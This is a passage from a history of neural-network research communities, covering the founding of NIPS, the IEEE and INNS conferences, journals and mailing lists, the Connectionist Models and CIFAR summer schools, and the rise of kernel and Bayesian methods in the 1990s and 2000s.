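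Posner had good connections in the Information Theory Group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which agreed to sponsor the conference. In Caltech's *The first NIPS (now NeurIPS)*, Abu-Mostafa explains that this is why the name includes "information processing" rather than "computation". Having an established sponsor spared the organisers the trouble faced by a much bigger conference in San Diego that year. Its organisers had gone to the local IEEE branch, but IEEE rules did not allow branches to sponsor international conferences, so headquarters had to create a special committee to make the event legitimate. The choice of sponsor probably also affected who came, since several papers at the first NIPS applied coding theory, the mathematics of sending messages reliably over noisy channels, to neural networks.

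Two members of the organising committee acted as liaisons to other fields. James Bower, a neurobiologist at Caltech, dealt with the Society for Neuroscience, and Larry Jackel of Bell Labs dealt with the American Physical Society, which became a cosponsor. Abu-Mostafa invited Carver Mead and Sejnowski to give the opening talks, Mead on engineering and Sejnowski on biology. The first proceedings, listed in dblp's *NIPS 1987*, include papers on a program that learned backgammon, several chip designs, a new learning method from Hinton and McClelland, and how catfish track their prey.

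This breadth mattered because hardly any university had a department of neural networks, so new researchers had to come from other departments. It also helped brain theorists. Experimental neuroscientists were sceptical of theory, and the writer in The Transmitter remembers NIPS as one of the few meetings where its value didn't have to be defended over and over.

Abu-Mostafa selected the papers strictly. When he wanted to reject one by a fellow organiser, Posner overruled him, saying "you can't go through life like this". It was the only time anyone overruled him on the programme. He doesn't give a rejection rate for 1987, but Lazzaro (1994), who helped choose papers for the conference seven years later, estimated that about 5% of submissions became talks and about 20% became posters. Referees now provided the criticism that Widrow had found lacking at Snowbird, but they did so before the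 meeting, when they read the submissions.

At a poster session, each author stands beside a display and explains the work to whoever stops. Many conferences use posters for papers that were not good enough for a talk, but Abu-Mostafa treated posters and talks as equal. He presented only one paper at the first NIPS and deliberately made it a poster, which he says persuaded people that he was serious.

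The conference combined equal status for posters with a single track of talks. The call for papers for the third meeting, which appeared in Dietterich's *News and Notes* (1989) in the journal *Machine Learning*, promised a "relatively small" conference with no parallel sessions. In a single track, a neurobiologist and a chip designer hear the same talks and can discuss them afterwards, but there is room for few talks. On Lazzaro's figures, four out of five accepted papers were posters. If authors had thought posters inferior to talks, many of the best would have sent their work to a conference that offered them a talk. The single track, the strict selection and the equal status of posters therefore depended on one another, and a conference that copied only one of them might not have gained much.

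Three days of workshops at Copper Mountain, a Colorado ski resort, followed the main meeting, according to the published programme (IEEE, 1987). Unlike the main meeting, the workshops ran in parallel, each on a narrow subject. NIPS (2001) later explained that the venue and timetable were meant to encourage "interaction, informality, and depth", much the same qualities that people valued at Snowbird. COSYNE, a meeting for theoretical and experimental neuroscientists that began in 2004, copied this arrangement in 2005, with a single-track meeting in a city followed by parallel workshops in the mountains.

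Most of the explanation for the founders' choices comes from Abu-Mostafa, who was looking back on a success. The 1987 programme and the 1989 call for papers confirm most of the choices themselves.

The founders soon let others run the conference. Posner and Abu-Mostafa asked Sejnowski to organise the second one, and by the third Scott Kirkpatrick of IBM was general chairman, Richard Lippmann of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran the programme, and Posner was only the liaison to the IEEE. Bower and Jackel stayed on as liaisons, so some experience carried over from year to year. Posner also set up a foundation, which still runs the conference. A foundation can sign contracts and save a surplus from a good year for a bad one. Without one, individuals bear the risk, as the founders of COSYNE found out when a hotel in Salt Lake City asked for a guarantee that could have cost one of them up to $100,000.

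### San Diego and the International Neural Network Society

The biggest meeting of 1987 was the IEEE's First International Conference on Neural Networks, held in San Diego that June. Robert Hecht-Nielsen and Bart Kosko, two engineers in the California defence industry, thought the field needed an open conference after Snowbird and asked Grossberg to chair it. There was almost no budget for publicity, so Grossberg and his colleague Gail Carpenter stuffed thousands of brochures into envelopes themselves, took them to the post office on Christmas Eve 1986, and spent the afternoon putting on the stamps.

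Olazaran gives the attendance as 1,500, while DARPA's study and Grossberg both put it near 2,000. Grossberg advised the study, so their figures may not be independent. By either count, attendance was roughly ten times that of Snowbird the year before.

The 1987 IEEE conference in San Diego was partly a trade fair. IEEE's *Conference Announcement* (1987) welcomed "neural network enthusiasts" from industry, academia and government and promised exhibits by about 30 organisations, of which about 25 appeared. Tech Monitor's *Neural nets show their paces and know their faces at San Diego* describes a system from Hecht-Nielsen's company that photographed visitors and greeted them by name when they came back. The company supplied false noses and beards for anyone who wanted to fool it. The circuit board inside cost $9,500. A program for simulating networks on a Macintosh cost $250, and its author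 hoped to sell it to people who did not want to get too involved in the mathematics.

Grossberg announced the International Neural Network Society (INNS) in his plenary lecture. It had 1,200 members by the end of the year, 3,071 by its first annual meeting, in Boston in September 1988, and 3,500 from 38 countries by 1989. Grossberg says loneliness drove him to start it. Editors at *Vision Research* and *Psychological Review* had returned his early articles without review, saying they did not publish that sort of thing, and he wanted students to be able to learn about the subject as if it were perfectly normal.

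The society also included people whom the San Diego psychologists and their friends had passed over. Grossberg had not been at the La Jolla workshop in 1979, but he founded the society and was its first president. Werbos chaired the society's 1994 congress, as INNS's *Past Neural Network Conference General Chairs* records.

| Meeting | Attendance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech workshop on the Hopfield model, about 1982 | 75 | Fesenmaier |
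| Santa Barbara, 1985 | 60 | Olazaran |
| Snowbird, April 1986 | 160 | Olazaran |
| First IEEE conference, San Diego, June 1987 | 1,500 to 2,000 | Olazaran; DARPA |
| First NIPS, Denver, November 1987 | About 750 | DARPA |
| Second IEEE conference, San Diego, July 1988 | 2,200 | Olazaran |
| Joint IEEE and INNS conference, Baltimore, June 1992 | 1,125 | Marks |
| Joint conference, Nagoya, October 1993 | About 1,500 | Marks |

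These large meetings were much less selective than NIPS. The 1991 joint conference in Singapore accepted 448 of the 543 papers submitted, or 83%. For its first annual meeting, which had about 600 papers, INNS asked only for abstracts and printed the accepted ones in a supplement to its journal. NIPS asked for summaries of up to 1,000 words, sent them to referees and published full papers. ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 1987* lists 90 from the first year. A conference that accepts nearly everything lets beginners present work and meet people, and many employers will pay for travel only if the traveller has a paper on the programme. But a hiring committee could learn very little about a candidate from an acceptance at such a conference.

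### Why NIPS became the lasting centre

NIPS became the main meeting of what is now a much bigger field, with more than 16,000 people registered to attend in person in Vancouver in December 2024. In 1993 a well-informed observer might well have expected the joint conferences to take that place, because they had more people and papers, the backing of two large organisations, and a choice of meetings in America and Asia. The joint conferences still continue, and in 2010 Grossberg could still describe them as the largest in the world devoted to neural networks.

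Ownership is part of the explanation. NIPS had its own foundation and no partner to split from, whereas the IEEE and INNS had merged their conferences in 1989. In January 1991 the IEEE's neural-network council voted to end that agreement after the 1992 Baltimore meeting, citing violations of the written terms. (Marks, who reports this, was the council's president and does not say what the violations were.) From 1993 the two bodies ran rival American conferences. INNS met in Portland that year and the IEEE in San Francisco, and the next year they met in San Diego and Orlando. Anyone with money for one trip had to choose. The two bodies later revived the joint series, but only after dividing their audience for several years.

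INNS and NIPS were also rivals, according to Bower (2024), who had helped to run NIPS and admits to being biased. In a mailing-list message headed *"Experienced" history of Neural Networks*, Bower recalls a period when one either did or did not belong to the club of people who got e-mails from Grossberg claiming to have been first. Grossberg did give up the INNS presidency to Widrow after 14 months, but he edited the society's journal until 2010. NIPS, whose founders had handed over the chairmanship after one year, was less closely tied to one person's claims.

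Subject matter also affected who came to the meetings. In July 1991 the IEEE council widened its field to include fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, and genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection. Its 1993 meeting in San Francisco was also a conference on fuzzy systems. That probably helped keep attendance up, but it gave people who cared mainly about learning in networks less reason to come. NIPS también moved towards machine learning in general. The neuroscientist who wrote for The Transmitter found that by the mid-1990s work on the brain had become "an afterthought" there, and left to start another meeting. NIPS lost some of the breadth that its liaisons had brought, but it moved towards the part of the field that later grew most.

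The design of NIPS seems to have helped it last, because selective proceedings kept their value after the boom ended, whereas a trade fair depends on commercial interest. But the leading people did not simply leave the large meetings for NIPS. Rumelhart chaired the joint conference in Seattle in 1991, and Jackel and Psaltis ran its programme. The features of NIPS also all arrived together, so nobody can say how much the single track, the foundation or a lucky drift in direction contributed.

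### Journals and mailing lists

Between meetings, researchers kept in touch through new journals. *Neural Networks*, the INNS journal that Grossberg founded, published its first volume in 1988. In 1989 Sejnowski started *Neural Computation*, which specialised in short papers. The British journals *Connection Science* and *Network* followed in 1989 and 1990, and so did the *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks*, which printed 10 of the 35 full papers submitted for its first issue.

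Crane had warned that a group can found its own journal to escape outside referees and so turn into a closed school. Connectionists had the opportunity to do this in the late 1980s, but a closed school was less likely because their journals belonged to rival groups, and an author whom one editor disliked could go to another. Established journals had also become more open to their work. *Cognition*, *Artificial Intelligence* and the *Proceedings of the IEEE* all published special issues on neural networks between 1988 and 1990. By 1994 *Neural Computation* had the highest impact factor (average citations per recent article) of any journal in the AI category, with the IEEE journal third and *Neural Networks* fourth. Much of this citation could be connectionists citing one another, though, so the rankings are better evidence of an active field than of outside respect.

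E-mail was faster, and Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh became the home of the Connectionists mailing list, which carried announcements and discussion to researchers elsewhere. McClelland had moved there from San Diego in the academic year 1984–85, when drafts of the PDP volumes were already circulating, and several other connectionists joined the faculty that year. Carnegie Mellon was also a stronghold of symbolic AI, and the two sides argued on an electronic bulletin board, which is preserved in UCLA's *PSPDP Bulletin Board*. A typical message on the mailing list, *Job opening at JPL* (Langenbacher, 1995), advertised work on neural-network chips at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. It passed through a Carnegie Mellon computer called "DST.BOLTZ", probably named after the Boltzmann machine and David S. Touretzky, a computer scientist at the university who edited the NIPS proceedings.

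Neuron Digest, which Peter Marvit compiled at Hewlett-Packard, bundled messages into issues for a wider readership. CCL's *Neuron*, a description of the digest, lists subjects from neurobiology and backpropagation to holography. The issue of 6 December 1990, *Neuron Digest V6 #69* (Marvit, 1990), combined notices about NIPS workshops with calls for papers from a machine-learning workshop and an IEEE conference on AI applications. One NIPS notice was for a workshop on 30 November or 1 December, so if it was meant as an invitation, it came out too late.

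The mailing lists cost little to run, and researchers could use them without a travel budget. A researcher with no colleagues nearby could learn which meetings were coming up, who was hiring and what people were arguing about. The summer schools that began in 1986 were meant to teach practical skills, which were harder to pass on through the lists.

### Cause or consequence

Olazaran sees this growth as a consequence, not a cause, of the reopening of the controversy over neural networks. In his account, the technical results came first, above all backpropagation, and people then flocked to the conferences because the field had become acceptable.

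The best-known result of the time was NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in a summer. It learned to read English text aloud by looking at seven letters at a time and choosing the sound of the middle one. After about 12 hours of training on 1,024 words, it got 95% right, and it scored 78% on further text from the same speaker. DECtalk, a commercial system based on hand-written rules, did better, but connectionists liked to point out that it had taken about 15 years to develop. Dennis Klatt, whose work DECtalk was based on, replied that the comparable part had taken three. A demonstration like NETtalk could draw a large audience without help from any society. INNS's *Society History* likewise says that the rediscovery of backpropagation sparked the resurgence during which INNS was founded.

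The dates mostly support Olazaran, since the PDP volumes and the article in *Nature* came out in 1986, before the crowds arrived in San Diego in June 1987. But even if the large turnout was a consequence of that work, there is good evidence that it became a cause of what happened next. Jasper Lupo, the DARPA official who commissioned the agency's 1987 study, wrote in its foreword that the reasons for it were "manifold", and the first he gave was that a meeting in San Diego had attracted almost 2,000 people. The study led to a proposal for a programme of $390 million over eight years, of which DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months. Olazaran himself says that the agency's involvement helped to make the field legitimate, all the more because DARPA had largely abandoned neural networks after *Perceptrons*.

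The San Diego conference was one of several reasons for DARPA's study. Lupo also mentioned projects in the armed services and national programmes in Europe and Japan, and his call for position papers drew nearly 300 replies. Grossberg traces the study to a year of lectures he gave at Lincoln Laboratory from 1985, and a Lincoln scientist, Alfred Gschwendtner, did suggest it to Lupo. DARPA might well have acted without the conference, though perhaps later or with less conviction.

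The crowds and the money also encouraged people to promise too much. Lupo told the 1988 San Diego conference that the technology was "more important than the atom bomb". Widrow complained in the study that hype cast a "dark shadow" over the field, but the trade press reported that he had wanted five times the $390 million. Law recounts in *Bell Labs and the 'neural' network, 1986–1996* that in 1989 Denker attacked consultants who sold neural networks as a general problem solver, although his own group had been happy to call the brain an "organic computer". The physicist Richard Feynman asked the study's panels three questions: what good are neural networks, how do you know that, and what other techniques do the same job, and how well? Nobody seems to have pressed speakers at Snowbird in 1986 on such questions.

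Olazaran's objection also conflicts with his own theory, which holds that a scientific controversy is settled when one side gathers more allies and resources than the other can match. Conferences, societies and journals are some of the main ways of gathering them. If the theory is right, it is hard to see how the San Diego conference could have been only a symptom of the field's acceptance. His claim also concerns only the explosion of 1986 to 1988, so it doesn't apply to the meetings in La Jolla and Rochester, which took place before the field was accepted.

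## The Connectionist Models Summer Schools and their successor

Between 1986 and 1993, four Connectionist Models Summer Schools each brought a few dozen graduate students together with many of the field's leading researchers, usually for about ten days. Several of the students are now among the best-known people in AI. It is hard to tell whether the schools contributed to their success, because they admitted students who already looked promising.

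### Pittsburgh, San Diego and Boulder

The first school met at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh in 1986, according to its organisers' foreword to a later volume of proceedings, *Connectionist Models* (Touretzky, Elman and colleagues, 1991). Yann LeCun, who was there, remembers the same place and year. Elman organised the third school, in San Diego, with Hinton as one of three advisers. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) later copied these schools but has not been quite accurate about where they began. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, describes the model as a school that Hinton had led in San Diego.

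One aim of the 1986 school was to help promising students at universities where few people worked on neural networks. LeCun was an extreme case. He told Mitchell that he could find nobody in France working on the kind of learning that interested him, and that his thesis supervisor knew nothing about it but agreed to sign the papers. He had met Sejnowski and Hinton in France in 1985, and Hinton invited him to Pittsburgh. There, McClelland handed out photocopied chapters of the PDP volumes, which were not yet in print, and everyone was talking about backpropagation. Although LeCun was still a student, Hinton let him present his own version of it.

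Mark Gluck of Rutgers University has published a group photograph that is probably from this school. He gives no event or date, but the photograph shows LeCun, Hinton, McClelland and Michael Jordan, along with many people who he says were graduate students at the time. It also shows Anderson and Willshaw, who had kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, and David Parker, who, like LeCun, had invented backpropagation independently. If the photograph dates from 1986, LeCun and Parker met the PDP group at the school in the same year that the group published the method. Gluck's list of names, which he says is incomplete, does not include Werbos.

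Touretzky organised the second school, also at Carnegie Mellon, from 17 to 26 June 1988. His call for applications, in Neuron Digest (1988), offered 50 places to graduate students who were already doing neural-network research. Applicants sent a CV and one paper, technical report or research proposal. Tuition and dormitory rooms were free, so students paid only for meals and travel. The Sloan Foundation, the US Air Force's research office and AAAI sponsored the school. AAAI's support is a little surprising, since symbolic AI had dominated its conferences.

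The call listed 18 teachers, including LeCun and Jordan, who had first met at the 1986 school, and Gail Carpenter, Grossberg's closest colleague. Carpenter's inclusion suggests that the quarrels between societies did not extend to the teaching. The organisers learned afterwards that the students had held extra sessions in their rooms after dinner, sometimes until well past midnight.

There was no school in 1989. The 1990 school was in San Diego because Sejnowski was moving there, and the Office of Naval Research and two private foundations helped to pay for it. Its 26 teachers included the chip designer Carver Mead and the philosopher Patricia Churchland. The organisers thought it felt more like a workshop than a course because so many students were already well into their own research.

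In 1990, each student's paper was assigned to one of the four editors of the proceedings (Touretzky, Elman, Sejnowski or Hinton), who sent detailed comments for the student to use in revising it. For a student whose own department had no connectionists, this may have been the most useful part of the exercise, since an ordinary conference referee would have written only a few lines and a decision. The book had 40 papers and 404 pages, compared with 527 pages for the 1988 volume, according to Morgan Kaufmann's publisher's announcement, *Connectionist Models Summer School Proceedings* (1991).

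### The 1993 school and its grant

The fourth school ran from 21 June to 3 July 1993 at the University of Colorado in Boulder, and the National Science Foundation gave $30,000 towards it. The grant record describes a 12-day programme in which about 20 leading researchers from the United States and Canada would teach 65 graduate students chosen by competition. The grant came to about $460 a student. US consumer prices have risen roughly 2.3-fold since 1993, so it was worth nearly $70,000 in 2026 dollars, or a little over $1,000 a student.

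The grant almost certainly didn't cover the full cost. The call for applications in Neuron Digest (1993) put room and board at about $300 per person. Paying that for 65 students would have taken $19,500 and left $10,500, or $525 for each of 20 teachers with nothing left for other expenses. AAAI and Siemens also contributed money, and foreign students paid their own fares. The largest contribution was probably the teachers' time, which their universities and companies in effect donated.

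The call offered only about 50 places, so the organisers may have added more when they applied for the grant. With 50 students, the grant comes to $600 each. Either way it was a small sum for a research agency, and it was meant to let the organisers choose students on merit. They hoped to pay room and board for everyone they accepted, whether or not a student's department had money.

Admission was more formal than in 1988. Only doctoral students could apply, and they had to submit a statement of purpose, a record of their courses and grades, and two letters of recommendation. Andreas Weigend, who had published in the 1990 volume while at Stanford, was now one of the five organisers, along with Elman, Touretzky, Smolensky and Michael Mozer of Colorado. The proceedings came to 411 pages, according to the library record of Mozer (1994), in *Proceedings of the 1993 Connectionist Models Summer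 School*.

### What students could not get at home

The case for the 1993 grant was that connectionism needed training in neurobiology, cognitive science, theory, computing methods, engineering and hardware, and that hardly any student could get all of these in one place. A lucky student might have access to a leading researcher in one or two of these fields. The 1990 papers cover about the same range, from a chip for following one voice among many to a model of how children learn verb endings. At the school, a psychology student could have asked Mead about chips in person instead of only reading about them at home.

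Students also learned methods early, as with backpropagation in 1986, and some did research while they were there. This mattered more than it would now because researchers had little software to share. LeCun and Léon Bottou, then a young student in Paris, later spent about six months writing a program to simulate neural networks because they had to build everything from scratch. Someone who had already got a network to train could save a beginner weeks. But the evidence that students swapped code is better for the later CIFAR school than for these four.

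Students also made friends at the schools. LeCun's English was poor, but Jordan spoke French, and they "became fast friends". Touretzky and colleagues recall that spirits were high in 1986 and that people formed lasting friendships. The midnight sessions of 1988 are better evidence of morale than these recollections, because the organisers had not planned them and the students had nothing to gain by pretending to enjoy themselves.

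Particular collaborations are difficult to trace to these schools. LeCun went to Toronto in 1987 to work with Hinton, and there he began the experiments that led to convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image. The two had already met at a workshop in France in 1985, where they found they could finish each other's sentences, so that workshop deserves more credit for their collaboration than the 1986 school does. At the school, LeCun met Jordan, reached an American audience and probably gained a good deal of confidence.

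The proceedings don't help much either. Going by the affiliations in the 1990 volume, only five of the 40 papers had authors at more than one institution, and only one of those five had authors in different countries. Kim Plunkett of Aarhus, who was already helping to run the school, wrote that one with a San Diego colleague. Students brought drafts or wrote up work they had begun at home, so any partnerships that began in La Jolla would have shown up in later papers, where nobody had any particular reason to mention a summer school.

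### Famous alumni and the selection problem

The lists of names are impressive. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The 1990 volume's list of accepted students includes Peter Dayan, now a leading theorist of how brains learn, Satinder Singh, who became prominent in reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), and David Chalmers, the philosopher of consciousness. It also includes Jürgen Schmidhuber, who helped to invent a kind of network with a long-lasting memory that later became standard in speech recognition. (Hinton and Rumelhart are on the list as well, so it evidently mixes in teachers and co-authors and is no use as a headcount.)

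The 1993 grant record credits the schools with an "extremely important catalytic effect" and states that many of the leading young researchers had attended one and that it had influenced their work. These claims are part of the case for funding another school, so they naturally present the earlier ones in a good light.

The alumni's success is weak evidence that the schools helped them, because the schools chose people who were likely to succeed anyway. In 1988 applicants had to be active in neural-network research and submit some of their work. In 1990 the organisers called their students "among the best and the brightest". A school that picked the strongest students in a small field would still have famous alumni 20 years later, even if it taught them nothing. Neural networks also went on to dominate AI, which can't be credited to any summer school, and this made the careers of people who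 would otherwise have been respected specialists in a small field.

A fairer test would compare students who only just got in with students who only just missed. If the organisers had ranked all their applicants and taken the top 50, the students ranked 41st to 50th would have been much like those ranked 51st to 60th on paper, and the main difference between the groups would be that one went to the school. The test would measure a more ordinary outcome than fame, such as whether each person was still publishing on neural networks ten years later.

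Even then, one school is too small to show whether attending helped. Suppose it raised a student's chance of staying in the field from 30% to 50%, a very large effect. With ten people in each group, we would expect five to stay against three, and a gap of that size often arises by chance. Detecting the effect four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 90 people in each group. Pooling all four schools would probably not provide that many without including applicants far from the borderline. Some of those who missed out would also have found help elsewhere, which would make the schools look less useful than they were.

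It isn't clear that anyone kept the rankings. LeCun came to the first school because Hinton invited him. That is a sensible way to find an isolated student, but it leaves no rejected applicant to compare him with. The next best evidence is something specific that a participant learned, or someone they met, that they probably wouldn't have come across otherwise. LeCun's friendship with Jordan is an example, and his talk may be another.

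### CIFAR starts again in 2005

The series stopped after 1993, just before neural networks fell out of favour again. The schools could not directly support anyone through the second lean period, although they had trained people who worked through it. Plunkett moved to Oxford and ran a two-week residential school on connectionist modelling. He was still advertising it ten years after the Boulder school, in *Oxford Connectionist Summer School* (Plunkett, 2003). He aimed it mainly at researchers who wanted to use neural-network models in their own teaching or research, and less at people trying to improve the networks.

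Hinton revived the older kind of school in Toronto in July 2005, as part of NCAP, the research programme he had started at CIFAR the year before. Bawagan (2018), in *CIFAR Summer School brings together the next generation of AI researchers*, confirms that he modelled it on the Connectionist schools he had organised with Sejnowski. The reason was much the same as in 1986. Deep learning (training networks with many layers) was not yet taught in ordinary university courses and got little space at AI conferences.

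Twenty-eight people spent a week in a windowless room with 1990s furniture. Sandusky describes them as "competitively selected", but in *'Future leaders'* (Hemmadi, 2024), Ruslan Salakhutdinov, one of Hinton's doctoral students, calls the event "Geoff Hinton's buddies coming together". Most participants came from the laboratories of Hinton in Toronto, Bengio in Montreal and LeCun in New York. Places may have been competitive, but being in the right laboratory must have helped a lot, so the selection problem is at least as bad here as it was in the 1980s.

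Teachers gave tutorials in the mornings, students presented their own research, and on some afternoons everybody wrote code to see what the latest models could do. The published programme for CIFAR's 2007 *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* lists five tutors and 21 shorter talks over five days, and the class was small enough that nearly everyone could give a talk. Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, spoke about modelling sequences, and others spoke about off-road robots, house prices and what happens when each eye sees a different picture.

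Hemmadi's interviews contain some of the most concrete evidence of what a school can do. Graham Taylor, then a student in Toronto, watched a student from Bengio's laboratory demonstrate the solution to a technical problem that Taylor had been working on for months, which saved him further months of work. Years later, when Taylor needed a federal grant for his first faculty job, his fellow student Hugo Larochelle gave him a copy of his own successful application, a favor few people would do for a stranger.

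One well-known paper also goes back to the school. Kyunghyun Cho had felt cut off as a doctoral student in Finland, where he knew the Canadian groups only from their papers. He joined Bengio's laboratory in early 2014 and soon afterwards attended the summer school, bringing his work on translation by neural networks. Conversations there led to a joint project between Toronto and Montreal on a program that writes captions for images. The paper appeared in 2015, with Salakhutdinov and Jimmy Ba of Toronto among its authors. The people involved trace the idea to that week, though the two laboratories might well have worked together anyway, since Cho was already in Montreal and they had known each other for a decade. No one has recorded a similar link for the 1990 proceedings.

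### From 28 people to 300

| Year | Length | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | A week | 28 | Sandusky |
| 2014 | A few days | About 40 | Hemmadi |
| 2016 | 7 days | More than 100 | Hemmadi |
| 2018 | – | More than 250 | Bawagan |
| 2019 | – | 300 | CIFAR |
| 2024 | 10 days | Nearly 200 | Sandusky |

By October 2024 the school had more than 2,700 alumni. If it never had more than about 40 people a year in its first ten years, it filled at most 400 places in that time, and some students came more than once. So at least 85% of the alumni attended from 2015 onwards, when neural networks were already well established, and the total doesn't show how much the school helped the field in hard times.

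As the school grew, it became harder for students to meet everyone or give a talk. In a class of 28, a student can meet everyone in a week by meeting about four people a day. The class of 2024 had nearly 200 students, so meeting everyone would have meant about 19 introductions a day for ten days. Cho found the 2014 school so small that "it was very easy to go from being an outsider to an insider". Two years later, Sarath Chandar, then a student in Montreal, found more than 100 people there. Only a few could give talks, and the rest showed posters.

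The students were different too. When a lecturer asked the class of 2024 what they worked on, the answers included ecology, epidemiology, finance and physics. Many had come to apply neural networks to their own subjects rather than invent new ones. *Twentieth edition of CIFAR's DLRL Summer School* (Sandusky, 2024) reports that about half were from abroad, from 25 countries. There were also more women than in the early years. A school like that serves a student from Cape Town much better than one that mostly takes people from three North American laboratories.

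Employers came as well. CIFAR's *The world's top AI talent convene in Edmonton* (2019) describes a career fair that attracted dozens of technology companies a year. In 2024 the staff gave out stickers promoting Canadian AI, and by then the school was clearly helping Canada to recruit. There was nothing wrong with this, and Chandar, by then a professor, found a student for his new laboratory by looking at posters in 2019. But the organisers of 1986 had wanted to help students who had nowhere to learn the subject, which is not the problem facing students whom dozens of companies are competing to hire.

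Taylor thinks the school has kept its research atmosphere better than NeurIPS, which he compares to an industry fair. He may be right, though he holds a CIFAR chair and has been involved with the school since it began. Students now pay more than they did in 1988, when tuition and a bed were free. In 2025 CIFAR charged a registration fee of 500 Canadian dollars, and most people also paid for their own travel and lodging.

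One advantage of the large school is that its applications could be used to settle what a summer school adds. In 2018 it took just over 250 students from 1,200 applicants. Two or three years of similar applications would supply 90 people just above the admission cutoff and 90 just below it. The answer would apply to the large school, however, and might be quite different for a school where each student spends a week in one room with 27 colleagues.

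CIFAR replaced the summer school in 2026 with the AI Frontiers School, and chose AI safety as its first subject. According to CIFAR, the Toronto course on 22 to 24 June was for master's students planning a doctorate and early doctoral students, and it ended with a half-day exercise in attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. CIFAR charged $250 but paid for lodging and for travel within Canada, partly restoring the old terms. The AI company Cohere was a sponsor, and its co-founder Nick Frosst gave a talk. In it he called much of the discussion of existential risk unrealistic, according to *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst on sovereign AI and building the future* (Romanska, 2026). Students of AI safety should probably hear that view from someone who holds it. But the course lasted only two and a half days, a quarter of the time the students of 1988 had to argue with their teachers and one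 another.

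## Out of fashion again, 1994 to 2013

Within a few years of the last Connectionist Models Summer School, neural networks were hard to publish, even at NIPS. Connectionists were still better off than in the 1970s. They had a conference, a yearly workshop at Snowbird, several journals and some permanent jobs, and from 2004 some of them had a research programme with its own funding. Neural networks returned to favour around 2012, but computers had become far faster by then, so it isn't clear how much the meetings contributed.

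### What the rival methods offered

Many machine-learning researchers moved in the 1990s to the support vector machine (SVM), which sorts examples into two classes by putting the widest possible gap between them. If x_i is an example, y_i is its class (+1 or −1), and w and b fix the position of the boundary, training means solving this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every example i

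The gap is 2/‖w‖ wide, so the smallest w gives the widest gap. The problem is convex, meaning that the quantity to minimise is shaped like a bowl, so any point from which no small step leads downhill is the lowest point. Two people with the same data therefore get the same machine. Theory also limited how much worse the machine would do on new examples than on the ones it was trained on, which reassured people with little data.

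Training a neural network offers no such guarantee. In his December 2007 talk *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, LeCun used the smallest possible example, a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output that must output 0.5 for 0.5 and −0.5 for −0.5. With the usual S-shaped response, the output is w₂ × tanh(w₁x). Weights of 2 and about 0.66 solve the task perfectly. So do −2 and −0.66, because the minus signs cancel. Halfway between these solutions, both weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input and gets both cases wrong. The error therefore rises between two lowest points, which cannot happen in a convex, bowl-shaped problem. In a larger network, this lack of convexity means training may stop at a poor solution.

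With only a straight boundary, an SVM could not compute "exclusive or", just as a single-layer network cannot. But training uses the examples only through products such as x·z, and a researcher can replace these with another function, called a kernel. For two inputs, the kernel K(x, z) = (1 + x·z)² expands to include the term 2(x₁x₂)(z₁z₂), so the machine behaves as if every example came with the product x₁x₂ as an extra input. If "on" is +1 and "off" is −1, that product is −1 when exactly one input is on and +1 otherwise, so a single weight on it is enough to compute "exclusive or". The researcher still has to choose the kernel, which determines the features the machine can use. LeCun told Mitchell that he found the theory "very cute" but a tangent, because he wanted machines that learned their own features.

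Bayesian methods start from a probability for each hypothesis and update it as data arrive:

p(hypothesis | data) ∝ p(data | hypothesis) × p(hypothesis)

The results of probabilistic methods include a measure of their uncertainty, which is useful when data are scarce. Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks, which join variables by explicit probabilities, became popular after his 1988 book. Haigh's history in Communications of the ACM quotes Stuart Russell as saying that leading researchers from both the logical and neural-network camps took up the probabilistic approach within a few years.

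Much of this competition came from the connectionists' own circle. Vladimir Vapnik, Corinna Cortes and others developed SVMs in the same Bell Labs group as LeCun. Gaussian processes, a Bayesian method that puts probabilities on whole functions, grew partly out of the discovery that they match a neural network with infinitely many hidden units (Corfield, 2006, *Back from NIPS 2006*). By LeCun's account, Bayesian networks reached machine learning at Snowbird, after Michael Jordan, his friend from the 1986 summer school, suggested inviting David Heckerman and other specialists to explain them. Snowbird was meant to bring in good ideas from neighbouring fields, and doing so helped to push neural networks aside.

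### Rejected papers and reluctant students

In Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, Yoshua Bengio remembers having to pressure his students to work on neural networks in the late 1990s and early 2000s. They were afraid that referees would reject their papers, and he says referees often did, for reasons like "We don't do neural nets anymore". LeCun told Mitchell that the subject became a "topic of mockery" and that referees rejected most papers on it until about 2007. Both accounts may be slanted, since the men's later success makes early rejection a better story and few authors think a rejection was deserved. The accounts are hard to check because NIPS kept its reviews confidential.

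The available records fit the general picture. KDnuggets (2000) listed that year's NIPS workshops, including one on kernel methods and one on software for Bayesian analysis. Among the later entries, the closest to connectionism was "Quantum Neural Computing". Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2000 Venue Overview* records 152 accepted papers, with Vapnik and two other specialists in kernel methods, Ralf Herbrich and Thore Graepel, among the most frequent authors. In Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2007 Venue Overview*, Alex Smola has the most papers, with five, and Bernhard Schölkopf, Olivier Chapelle and Arthur Gretton have three each. All four were known for kernel methods. Counting prolific authors is a crude substitute for counting papers by method, because a few authors account for only a small part of the programme.

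Corfield's report is better evidence, because he wrote it in the week after NIPS 2006 and had no stake in neural networks. His colleagues in Tübingen used kernel methods. He wrote that it had looked as though "neural networks had had their day" until Bengio described a new way to train deep ones.

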